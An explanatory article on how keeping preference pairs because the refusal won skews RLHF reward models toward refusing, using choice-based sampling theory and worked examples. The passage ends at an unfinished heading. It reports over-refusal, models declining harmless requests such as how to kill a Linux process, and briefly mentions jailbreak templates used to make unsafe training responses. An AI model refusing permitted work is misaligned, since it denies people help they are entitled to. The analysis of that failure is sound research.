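# How outcome-dependent selection of feedback data distorts learned reward models

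## How preference data are collected and selected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on judgements of its answers. A judge, either a person or another AI model, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many of these comparisons to score responses. The developer then uses the scores to train the language model. This process shapes much of how chat assistants respond, including when they refuse.

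Developers rarely sample comparisons at random for safety work. Instead, they search for particular cases, such as prompts that ask for help with a crime or answers that users complained about. Sometimes they select on the prompt alone, and sometimes they keep a comparison because of which response won. Keeping data with a probability that depends on the label is called outcome-dependent selection; econometricians know it as choice-based sampling and epidemiologists as case-control sampling. In preference data, it can lead a reward model to score refusals too high, and a language model trained on those scores may then refuse requests it should answer.

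### From comparisons to a fine-tuned model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects preferences and fits the reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model, called the policy at this step, against the reward model's scores.

Preference data typically consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one the judge preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes early work in which people instead picked from four completions at once. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the judge prefers a response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers often keep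 only which response was preferred before they train on the data. Because the label is relative, the chosen response can be wrong, as long as the judge found the other one worse.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

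P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. The lead is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so if judges prefer A to B four times out of five, A should score ln 4, or about 1.39, above B.

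The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into a single number. For each pair the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points adds 0.13 to the total loss, and one that it ranks wrongly by 2 points adds 2.13. Minimising the average loss over the dataset is maximum likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes it as logistic regression on reward differences. This description is useful because statisticians worked out long ago how selected samples affect logistic regression.

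Only differences within a prompt enter this loss. Add any amount c(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x, and it cancels:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

A reward model learns about refusing only through the difference in score between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt, so comparing the scores of refusals to different prompts is not useful. The direct evidence on that difference comes from mixed pairs, in which one response refuses and the other complies.

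The policy step uses the same gaps. The developer maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Zhao derives the ideal result:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and a constant c(x) contributes the same factor to the numerator and denominator, so it cancels again. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, fits the policy directly to the pairs without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so the selection of pairs can affect the policy under DPO too.

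*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the fitted score depends on the sampling scheme as well as on the label model and the loss. The score is therefore not a neutral record of what people prefer.

### Why developers enrich safety data

A random sample of conversations would contain little material for safety training. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) analysed 450 real user prompts about security and privacy, where one might expect trouble, and found that 31 (6.9%) asked for something harmful or offensive. Other kinds of worrying conversation seem to be rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes those that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* examined about 1.5 million interactions from one week of December 2025 for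 signs that an assistant might weaken a user's own judgement, and found that the vast majority showed no meaningful potential for it.

Failures are rarer still, because a model with safety training declines most of the harmful requests it receives. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful queries. With one reply per query, all but the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave harmful replies to no more than about 1.6% of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of queries that drew at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% with one reply per query to 74% with 10,000.

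If one prompt in 200 is harmful and the model fails on 1.6% of those, a random sample of 100,000 conversations will contain about 500 harmful requests and eight failures. Human comparisons are expensive (Lambert mentions hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, for a serious effort), so developers are reluctant to spend that money on the 99,500 conversations that contain nothing to refuse.

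Developers choose which safety data to include, so the mix depends on how they select it. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), 67.13% of the safety-related prompts fall into one category, illicit behaviour. Such a mix may not match what users ask. Whether the mismatch does any harm depends on what information the developer used to select the data.

### What the selection looks at

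Developers can choose by the prompt alone. This is prompt selection, and red-team prompts, which people write to provoke bad behaviour from a model, are the standard case. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), researchers gathered requests from 31 public red-team sources and took only the column that held the request. After filters for length, content and duplicates they had 183,660 distinct requests. From these they wrote pairs of a different sort, a harmful request beside a harmless twin, and ran a check on the labels. The check flagged 5.26% of the pairs. They kept every one and recorded the flag as a note, which means that no verdict on a label decided what stayed in. (A public red-team collection may of course have an outcome filter in its own past, if its makers saved only the attacks that worked.)

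A developer can also choose which responses the judge compares. Developers commonly draw both from a recent version of the model being trained, or from a closely related model. Lambert explains that they do this because models differ in writing style and comparisons from a related model transfer better. Zhao adds that the source of the rejected responses determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn a coarse preference for refusing, or for a certain format, and nothing about subtle factual errors. A developer who pairs a refusal with a compliant answer on every borderline prompt will get far more mixed pairs than chance would produce. However, this selection happens before the judge compares the responses, so either one can still win.

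In outcome-dependent selection, the developer chooses which comparisons to include after learning which response is preferred. For example, a team might review comparisons on borderline prompts and keep those in which a refusal won, because they seem to teach safety. Or the team might start from a reported failure. After a user flags an answer that gave dangerous help, someone writes a refusal as the preferred response and adds the pair to the training set. Nobody reports the thousands of similar prompts on which the compliant answer was fine, so this method leaves them out.

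Selecting examples by outcome changes the error rates measured in testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* presents evaluations built around cases in which existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". That warning is enough for a test set, because readers can allow for it when they interpret the results, but there is no way to include such a warning in a training loss.

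Selecting pairs by verdict differs in kind from selecting prompts or responses, because it can misrepresent how often judges preferred each answer. Suppose judges compare a compliant answer with a refusal in 1,000 pairs on similar borderline prompts, and the compliant answer wins 800 times. Removing half the prompts by topic leaves the reward model with less data, but the judges' verdicts on each remaining prompt are split as before. Changing the responses changes what the judges compare, but doesn't filter their verdicts. If the dataset instead keeps all 200 refusal wins and only 200 of the 800 compliant wins, the reward model learns that judges are indifferent between refusing and helping, when they in fact preferred helping four times out of five. An audit for labelling mistakes would not detect this distortion, because all 400 labels accurately record the judges' verdicts.

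The logit theory of selected samples gives the exact size of this shift, which acts as a bonus for refusing in a reward model. Under the same theory, prompt selection does not distort the learned rewards if the reward model is flexible enough to fit the judges' true preferences on each kind of prompt. Otherwise, the mix of prompts can affect the rewards too.

### The safety data of Nemotron 3 Nano

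Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open language model with 31.6 billion parameters, is a useful exception because its appendix describes how the company made its preference pairs for safety.

NVIDIA first selects unsafe prompts from two content-safety datasets and two collections of common jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. It balances these with safe prompts from one of the content-safety datasets.

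For each harmful prompt, NVIDIA pairs a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one. To get the safe response, it wraps the prompt in instructions that lead the model to refuse well. For self-harm prompts, for example, the instructions encourage the model to mention a suicide-prevention helpline. To get the unsafe response, NVIDIA either uses a jailbreak template to elicit a harmful answer or gives the model the prompt directly and uses a content-safety classifier to select the harmful replies.

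For a safe prompt, the chosen response is instead an answer to the unmodified prompt that the classifier finds safe. The rejected response is a needless refusal, which NVIDIA produces with a refusal template. Five open-source models generate the candidates for both safe and unsafe prompts. NVIDIA keeps only safe candidates for the chosen side and only unsafe or needlessly refusing ones for the rejected side, then randomly draws one of each per prompt.

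Selection depends on the outcome in the steps before the random draw, but not in the draw itself. The classifier determines whether an ordinary answer to a safe prompt can count as chosen and whether a direct answer to a harmful prompt can count as rejected. The final filters check each candidate for the property required of a chosen or rejected response. The label is determined by the class of the responses, without a judge comparing them, so the safe response is always chosen on harmful prompts and the helpful one on safe prompts.

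This is far from a random sample of verdicts, but it is hard to object to in clear cases, where any sensible judge would reach the same verdicts. The needless refusals are included so that the two halves of the data push in opposite directions. Ambiguous prompts would be a problem, because real judges would disagree about them, while this design bases the verdict on which list the prompt came from. A less obvious risk is that the classifier could mistake all five models' ordinary answers to a harmless but alarming prompt for unsafe ones. That prompt would then be dropped, although a reward model needs examples of refusals losing on such prompts. The appendix doesn't report how many candidates were discarded, so nobody outside NVIDIA can tell how often this happens.

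The reward model that NVIDIA trains on these pairs, together with human comparisons, is a generative reward model rather than a Bradley-Terry model. It reasons in text about both responses, then writes a helpfulness score for each and a ranking. The two types can learn from similar data, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the source of some of NVIDIA's human comparisons, describes training both. But the logistic algebra applies exactly only to the Bradley-Terry type, which limits what one can infer from this case.

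The other detail concerns a different stage, where the model trains on tasks with checkable answers. NVIDIA drops the tasks that an earlier version of the model already solves every time. This selects tasks by outcome, but the model then earns its reward on new attempts at the remaining tasks, so the outcomes used to select tasks never enter the loss. By contrast, when someone keeps a preference pair because the refusal won, that outcome does enter the loss.

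### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the prompt asks. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request that the model should answer. Anthropic uses the term for refusing benign prompts in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that was asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. The model replied that it could not help to harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert points to both training and deployment settings, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), as possible causes.

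The usual measure is the share of a fixed set of harmless prompts that a model refuses. XSTest and OR-Bench are public test sets made up largely of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Testers also use them on guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts, by counting the harmless prompts that the guard flags. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a rate of 6.8% on XSTest for one version of a guard. Another version, trained without ordinary harmless text, gave scores near 1, the harmful end of its scale, to 7–11% of ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. A test made up only of alarming-sounding prompts could easily miss this problem.

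A low over-refusal rate proves little on its own, since a model that answers everything never over-refuses. Developers therefore report it alongside the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The two rates can rise together, but they don't always. In cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests about as often as other recent Claude models and still helped with benign security work.

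Classifying replies has also become harder because OpenAI now trains its models to give what it calls safe completions. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, these can be partial or high-level answers that leave out unsafe detail. Whoever writes the scoring rules must decide whether a partial answer to a harmless question counts as over-refusal.

Not every refusal comes from the policy. When outside testers ran Claude Fable 5 in 2026, separate safety classifiers blocked some of their questions, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testers handled this differently. Artificial Analysis found that an older model answered instead on roughly 8% of tasks, and it counted those answers. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Neither approach measures a reward model,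 so a researcher who wants to trace over-refusal back to preference data has to test the policy with such classifiers switched off.

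## What choice-based sampling does to a logit model

Economists encountered outcome-dependent selection when they surveyed commuters. Suppose a city wants to know how travel times and fares affect whether people take the train or drive to work. The usual methods assumed that researchers sampled travellers at random and then recorded their choices. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, analysed what happens when researchers instead sample people by their choice, questioning train passengers at the station and drivers at the car park. This is often cheaper than interviewing commuters at home, and they expected similar savings wherever people cluster by what they chose, as students do at schools and workers at their jobs.

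The mix of choices in such a sample depends on where the interviewers stood. If nine commuters in ten drive, and the interviewers question 500 drivers and 500 train passengers, the train's share in the data is five times its share in the city. In the logit model, a standard model for such choices, this biases only the constant terms, by an amount that the analyst can compute from the sampling rates. This result holds only under conditions that preference data don't always meet.

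### How the intercept absorbs the selection

Take a case with features x that either ends in some event or does not. The logit model assumes that the log-odds of the event are a straight-line function of the features:

ln [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] = α + βx

Here p(x) is the probability of the event. The intercept α is the log-odds when x is zero, and the slope β is the change in the log-odds when x rises by one. If there are several features, each has its own slope. The Bradley-Terry model has the same left-hand side, but its right-hand side is the difference between two scores.

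Now suppose that someone keeps each event with probability π₁ and each non-event with probability π₀, without looking at x. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an event among the kept cases with features x is

P(event | x, kept) = π₁ p(x) / [π₁ p(x) + π₀ (1 − p(x))]

The probability of a non-event among the same cases has π₀ (1 − p(x)) on top and the same denominator. Dividing one by the other gives the odds in the sample, which are the true odds multiplied by π₁/π₀. Taking logarithms,

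log-odds in the sample = α + ln(π₁/π₀) + βx

So the intercept rises by ln(π₁/π₀) and the slope does not change. Breslow and Day (1980), in *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, give this derivation for case-control studies of disease, which typically include most of the available patients (the cases) and a small fraction of the healthy population (the controls). Only the ratio of the two sampling rates matters, so keeping every event and half the non-events shifts the intercept as much as keeping 10% of events and 5% of non-events.

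Suppose 1% of 100,000 cases are events. A researcher keeps all 1,000 events and a random 1,000 of the 99,000 non-events, so π₁ is 1 and π₀ is 1/99. The intercept rises by ln 99, or about 4.6, which multiplies the odds of an event by 99. A case with a true event probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so a model fitted to the sample gives it a probability of 50%.

| True probability | True log-odds | Log-odds in the sample | Probability predicted from the sample |
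|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −2.31 | 9% |
| 1% | −4.60 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 2.40 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 4.60 | 99% |

Choice-based sampling preserves the order of the cases and the difference in log-odds between any two of them, but it distorts their predicted probabilities. This doesn't affect anyone who uses the fitted model only to rank cases, but someone who acts whenever the predicted probability exceeds 50% will act on every case with a true probability above 1%.

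### Why the odds ratio survives

A two-by-two table shows the same thing without a formula. Suppose some of the 100,000 cases had an exposure, such as smoking, and the events and non-events divide as follows.

| | Events | Non-events | Share with the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, exposed | 600 | 19,800 | 2.9% |
| Population, unexposed | 400 | 79,200 | 0.5% |
| Sample, exposed | 600 | 200 | 75% |
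| Sample, unexposed | 400 | 800 | 33% |

In the population, the odds of the event are 600/19,800 for the exposed and 400/79,200 for the unexposed, a ratio of six. In the sample, the odds are 600/200 and 400/800. The ratio is still six because the researcher divided both non-event counts by 99, and that factor cancels. In a logit model with exposure as its only feature, the slope is the logarithm of this odds ratio, ln 6 or about 1.79, in both datasets.

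Sampling does change other comparisons, including the ratio of probabilities, which many readers would find natural to report. The exposed are 5.9 times as likely as the unexposed to have the event in the population, but only 2.25 times as likely in the sample. The sample ratio depends on how many non-events the researcher kept.

The table also shows why researchers sample this way. The standard error of the log odds ratio is about 0.065 with all 100,000 cases and 0.10 with the 2,000 selected cases. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 events and give a standard error near 0.46. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the design to political scientists who study war. Their dataset had 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 of the pairs were at war. They estimated that keeping all the wars and few of the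 peaceful pairs could save a researcher about 99% of the non-fixed costs of collecting new variables. They also advised against collecting more than roughly two to five non-events per event, since each further one adds little information.

### From an identity to an estimator

The Bayes calculation describes the probabilities in the sample, but it does not quite prove that an ordinary logit program gives the right slopes. It assumes that each person is kept or dropped independently, whereas researchers usually fix the numbers of cases and controls in advance. Anderson supplied the missing proof in 1972 for features that take a limited set of values, according to *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling* (Breslow, Robins and Wellner, 2000). Prentice and Pyke extended the proof to features of any kind in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control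 Studies* (1979). They showed that the analyst can fit the model as if the researcher had sampled people first and waited to see who fell ill, and that the standard errors of the odds ratios are also correct.

King and Zeng note that epidemiologists credit Prentice and Pyke with this result, while econometricians credit Manski and Lerman, who attributed it to an unpublished comment by the economist Daniel McFadden.

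Econometricians also wanted estimators for choice models other than the logit. Manski and Lerman's estimator, which weights the observations, works for these models but does not use all the information in the data. Cosslett (1981), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Choice-Based Samples*, found one that meets a standard criterion for using the information fully in large samples, but it proved very hard to compute. Imbens (1992), in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, matched its precision with an easier calculation that works whether the analyst knows the population share of each choice exactly, partly or not at all.

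No estimator can recover the logit intercept from the selected sample alone, which Breslow and colleagues state as a property of the model. A population in which 1% of cases are events, with events sampled at 99 times the rate of non-events, can produce exactly the same data as one in which half are events and both groups are sampled at the same rate. Telling the two populations apart requires outside information, such as the sampling rates or the true share of events. With that information, an analyst can subtract the shift caused by sampling from the intercept (prior correction) or reweight the data.

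### More than two alternatives

Commuters may also have a bus, or a bicycle. The multinomial logit model gives each alternative i a utility Vᵢ and assumes that

P(i | x) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

The utility usually contains terms for travel time and cost, plus an alternative-specific constant, which covers whatever makes people favour alternative i when times and costs are equal. If the sample keeps people who chose i with probability Rᵢ, the same use of Bayes' rule gives

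P(i | x, kept) = exp(Vᵢ + ln Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ + ln Rⱼ)

Choice-based sampling shifts each constant by ln Rᵢ but leaves the coefficients on time and cost unchanged. Only differences between utilities affect the probabilities, so analysts set one constant to zero and measure the others against it. *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data* (Hosek, 1979) states that estimates from unweighted data are consistent, meaning they approach the true values as the sample grows, for everything except the intercepts.

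This result depends on the logit form. Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, examined a wider family of models that includes the nested logit, which groups related alternatives. In these models, the exponent for alternative i contains an extra term, ln Gᵢ, that depends on the utilities of several alternatives. Selection adds ln Rᵢ to the exponent without changing Gᵢ, but adjusting the constant in Vᵢ to absorb ln Rᵢ also changes Gᵢ. In general, no choice of constants reproduces the probabilities in the sample, so an ordinary fit partly compensates by shifting the coefficients on time and cost.

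Bierlaire and colleagues measured the bias on 507,600 artificial Swiss travellers, whose choices among train, car and a planned high-speed line called Swissmetro followed a nested logit with known coefficients. Train users made up 13.4% of the population but 60% of each sample. Across 100 samples of 5,000, the ordinary estimate of the coefficient on Swissmetro travel time averaged −0.0042, against a true value of −0.0081. The cost coefficient averaged −0.0066, against a true value of −0.0083. Dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient gives the amount a traveller would pay to save time on the new line, and the biased averages put this amount about a third too low.

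The slopes are not always distorted this much. In a similar exercise on home heating in Québec, the cost coefficients were only 4% to 9% too large, within sampling error, although the grouping parameter was clearly wrong (2.16 instead of 3). In a special class of grouped models, the constants do absorb the effect of selection if the sampling rate is the same for all alternatives in a group.

### When the slopes move too

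Choice-based sampling does not distort the slopes if the logit formula is correct, every outcome has its own constant (with one fixed at zero), selection depends only on the outcome, and the sample includes some cases of every outcome. Textbook examples meet all four conditions by construction, but real samples often do not.

A formula can be wrong simply because it leaves out an interaction between two features. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) gives an example with a hypothetical disease, where 10% of people have a family history of it and half the population eats oatmeal. Oatmeal raises the log-odds of disease from −4 to −1 in people with a family history and lowers them from −5 to −10 in everyone else. A logit with only one slope for each feature cannot represent an effect that changes direction. When this model is fitted to a large random sample, the oatmeal slope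 is 1.4 and oatmeal looks harmful, but with equal numbers of sick and healthy people the slope is −0.83 and oatmeal looks protective.

The reversal happens because a logit fit matches probabilities, and a probability near zero barely changes even when its log-odds change a lot. In the full population, the disease is appreciably common only among people with a family history, so they largely determine the oatmeal slope. Equal sampling adds 3.8 to everyone's log-odds. This raises the probability of disease from 0.7% to 24% for people with no family history who avoid oatmeal, so the slope now also depends substantially on the 90% of the population without a family history. Subtracting 3.8 from the intercept leaves the slope at −0.83. Sampling two controls per case would produce a different slope again. Adding the missing interaction makes the formula correct again and removes the problem.

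Researchers disagree about how much this should worry an analyst. King and Zeng describe the usual logit estimates, once corrected for sampling, as only "slightly less robust" to a wrong formula than weighted ones. Xie and Manski, in *The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples* (1989), advise against analysing such samples as if they were random unless the researcher believes the logit formula. The stricter advice seems the better default, because the known shift in the intercept puts no limit on how far a slope can move, although the oatmeal example is extreme and was built to produce a reversal. Fithian and Hastie add that enlarging the formula until it is correct is rarely practical, since 1,000 features yield 500,500 squares and pairwise products before counting cubic terms. *Surprise sampling* (2020) repeats the warning for very large datasets, from which analysts drop common cases to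 save computing time. A neural network can represent far more interactions than a linear formula, so how badly a reward model violates the condition that the formula be correct is an empirical question.

Choice-based sampling adds a constant shift to the log-odds, which biases the slope if the model has no constant term. For example, suppose the log-odds of driving are exactly 0.5 for each ten minutes that driving saves, and zero when it saves nothing. Travellers who save ten or twenty minutes then have log-odds of 0.5 and 1.0. A survey that samples drivers at four times the rate of train passengers adds ln 4, or 1.39, to both, giving 1.89 and 2.39. A model with a constant still recovers the slope of 0.5. Without one, the line has to pass through zero, so the fitted slope is between 1.19 and 1.89, at least twice the true value. The same problem applies to preference data, because the standard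 Bradley-Terry model has no free constant.

Selection that looks at the outcome and the features together can bias a slope even when the formula is right. The shift is then ln[π₁(x)/π₀(x)], which varies with x, and the model has no way to separate this variation from a real effect. In the two-by-two table, suppose that the researcher keeps exposed non-events at half the rate of unexposed ones. The sample then has 100 exposed non-events instead of 200, and the odds ratio doubles from 6 to 12. (Selection on the features alone does no such harm: as Imbens shows, their distribution drops out of the likelihood if the formula is correct.)

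Researchers can make this mistake without noticing. King and Zeng describe a study that compares everyone with liver cancer from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients all sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests. The comparison group wasn't filtered that way, so anything associated with seeking care will look like a cause of liver cancer. One remedy is to draw the comparison group from people who took the same test and turned out to be healthy, though the conclusions then apply only to people who get tested. An analyst can also subtract the varying shift if the researcher chose the sampling rates deliberately and recorded them, but in the hospital study no one knows the rates.

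If interviewers visit only the station, every traveller in the data took the train. The formula for the shift then divides by zero, and raising the intercept always improves the fit, so the data contain no information about the slopes. The same problem can occur when the sample includes both outcomes but one group contains only events. If the researcher drops all 200 exposed non-events from the table and keeps the 800 unexposed ones, the estimated odds ratio is infinite. Keeping only a handful of non-events from both groups makes the estimate finite but too imprecise to be useful. With two exposed and eight unexposed non-events, the estimated odds ratio is still 6, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.3 to 28.

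## How selecting on the winner becomes a reward for refusing

The Bradley-Terry model has no intercept to absorb the shift that choice-based sampling causes. When developers preferentially select pairs that a refusal won, the shift instead raises the reward model's scores for refusals.

### Why a Bradley-Terry model has no intercept

*ROC Analysis for Paired Comparison Data* (2022) points out that "success" in a paired comparison depends on which competitor the analyst treats as the reference. The same match, or the same preference pair, can therefore enter the data as a 1 or a 0, whereas nobody can accidentally swap the labels for whether a commuter drove or took the train. The model is a logistic regression with one column per competitor, with +1 for the reference, −1 for its opponent and 0 for everyone else.

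A constant c can be added to the log-odds that A beats B only if c is zero. The log-odds that B beats A must be the same number with the opposite sign, but swapping the names in the formula adds c again instead of subtracting it. A constant also wouldn't help in the usual training loss, which always puts the chosen response first. Because the first response always wins, the constant would grow without limit.

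A constant term makes sense when the order of the two options means something. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes a version for sport in which playing at home multiplies a team's odds of winning by a fixed factor. The same term can cover taste tests in which judges favour whatever they try first. But it could not account for the selection of refusals if refusals appear first as often as second.

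The shift therefore needs a feature that differs between the two responses. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes between chatbot answers on the French platform Compar:IA, includes such features in its regression. Each row contains +1 and −1 for the two chatbots, along with the differences between their answers in presentation features such as length, and each difference gets its own coefficient. A column for refusing would hold +1 if only A refuses, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. It changes sign when A and B swap places, as every Bradley-Terry term must. A neural reward model has no such column, but it can learn to tell a refusal from an answer, which serves the same purpose.

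### The refusal bonus

The result below is derived from the classical theorem on choice-based sampling, not quoted from research on reward models. A mixed pair on prompt x contains a refusal R and a compliant answer C. Let r be the true reward, meaning scores that reproduce the judges' preference probabilities. The true odds that the refusal wins are exp(r(x, R) − r(x, C)).

A developer keeps the pair with probability s_R if the refusal won and s_C if the answer won. The selection ratio is k = s_R / s_C. By Bayes' rule, selection multiplies the odds by k:

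odds(refusal won | kept) = k · exp(r(x, R) − r(x, C))

Taking logarithms gives the gap that a reward model fits to the kept pairs:

fitted gap = r(x, R) − r(x, C) + ln k

The term ln k is the refusal bonus. A Bradley-Terry model cannot set every gap separately, so the derivation must also show that one set of scores can produce all the gaps. Adding ln k to the score of every refusal, and nothing to the answers, shifts each gap between a refusal and an answer by ln k and does not change the gaps between two refusals or two answers, as required.

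The selected data therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, but one whose scores include the bonus. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) restates the standard theorem that maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true scores as the number of comparisons grows. With selected pairs, the estimates converge just as reliably to the true scores plus the bonus.

Econometrics has a closely related result. In 1978 McFadden was modelling where people choose to live. A city has too many homes to include them all, so he kept the chosen home and a sample of the others. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) restates his theorem. The researcher must correct the utility of each home in the reduced set by adding the logarithm of the probability of drawing that same set if that home had been the chosen one.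 A preference pair is a set of two, and the corresponding probabilities are s_R and s_C.

If these probabilities are equal, a condition called uniform conditioning, the corrections cancel. In Guevara's example, a researcher keeps the chosen alternative and draws two of the other nine at random, so the chance of any particular set is 1/36, whichever of its members was chosen. A developer who selects pairs by prompt, or picks the responses before anyone judges them, also meets the condition. A developer who is more likely to keep a pair when the refusal wins than when the compliant response wins violates it.

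### A thousand mixed pairs

In the earlier example of 1,000 mixed pairs on borderline prompts, the compliant answer won 800 times. If the developer keeps all 200 refusal wins but only a fifth of the compliant wins, or 160, refusals win 200 of the remaining 360 pairs, which is 55.6% instead of 20%. The log-odds of a refusal winning rise by ln 5, or 1.61, from −1.39 to +0.22. The reward model now scores refusing above helping, even though the judges preferred helping.

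The table shows other filters, all of which keep the 200 refusal wins.

| Compliant wins kept | Selection ratio | Refusal bonus | Share won by the refusal | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 0 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.69 | 33% | −0.69 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.39 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 160 | 5 | 1.61 | 55.6% | 0.22 |
| 40 | 20 | 3.00 | 83% | 1.61 |
| 8 | 100 | 4.61 | 96% | 3.22 |

The reward model ranks the refusal above the answer once the selection ratio exceeds the judges' true odds in favour of the answer. At a ratio of 5, this happens on every prompt where judges prefer the answer less than five times in six. On a plainly harmless prompt, where they prefer it 99 times in 100, the same bonus reduces the reward gap in favour of answering from 4.60 to 2.99, so the predicted probability that the answer wins is still about 95%. A ratio of 100 would reverse the ranking even on this prompt.

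Ordinary tests can miss this bias or even favour the biased model. Zhao recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on later behaviour, rather than by its raw scores. But if the held-out pairs come from the same selected dataset, the biased model ranks 55.6% of them correctly, while a model with the judges' true preferences ranks only 44.4% correctly. The biased model also looks perfectly calibrated, because it predicts that refusals win 55.6% of the time, which matches the selected data. On the original 1,000 pairs, the biased model would be right 20% of the time and the unbiased one 80%.

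### Which comparisons keep their true gaps

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and the developer selects mixed pairs at a ratio of 5.

| Response | True score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rambling answer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite refusal | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Curt refusal | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The clear answer still scores 1.0 above the rambling one, and the polite refusal still scores 0.6 above the curt one, so a benchmark that only compared answers with answers would not detect the problem. Originally, both answers scored above both refusals. Now the polite refusal scores highest, and the curt one scores above the rambling answer. Since only the gaps between scores matter, the change is equivalent to a penalty of 1.6 for answering.

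This holds even if the developer applies the filter to all pairs, not only mixed ones. When both responses refuse, the winner is a refusal either way, so the filter is equally likely to keep the pair whichever response won. The filter in the running example would discard four fifths of the comparisons between two answers, which makes the scores of answers less precise but does not bias them.

### When the selection ratio varies

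Developers are unlikely to filter every topic equally. Fithian and Hastie note that the formula still holds when filtering varies by prompt. Each prompt then gets its own bonus, ln k(x). A flexible reward model can also represent this, by raising the reward for refusals more on some prompts than on others.

The 1,000 pairs might be split into 500 about medicine and 500 about chemistry, each with 100 refusal wins and 400 compliant wins. The developer keeps every medical pair and all the chemistry refusal wins, but only 20 of the chemistry compliant wins. In chemistry, refusal wins are therefore kept at 20 times the rate of compliant wins. A reward model that can tell the topics apart learns no bonus for refusing in medicine, but learns a bonus of ln 20 ≈ 3.00 in chemistry, where refusals now lead by ln(100/20) ≈ 1.61.

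Someone who audited only the totals would miss the complete reversal in chemistry. The kept data contain 200 refusal wins and 420 compliant wins, which gives log-odds of −0.74 and an apparent bonus of 0.64. That bonus looks too small to change which response wins. It is also well below 1.5, the average of the two true bonuses, because the filter left so few chemistry pairs.

The ratio can also depend on the particular response. Suppose reviewers apply the ratio of 5 only to polite refusals and keep all pairs that include a curt one. Polite refusals then gain 1.61 against answers, and curt refusals gain nothing. To fit these comparisons with answers, polite refusals would have to score 2.21 above curt ones, but direct comparisons between the two still give a gap of 0.6. No set of scores fits all three kinds of comparison, so the kept data violate the Bradley-Terry model even if the judges'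 own preferences followed it. The fitted scores then match the comparisons only approximately, and the formula for the bonus is no longer exact.

### When only refusal wins are kept

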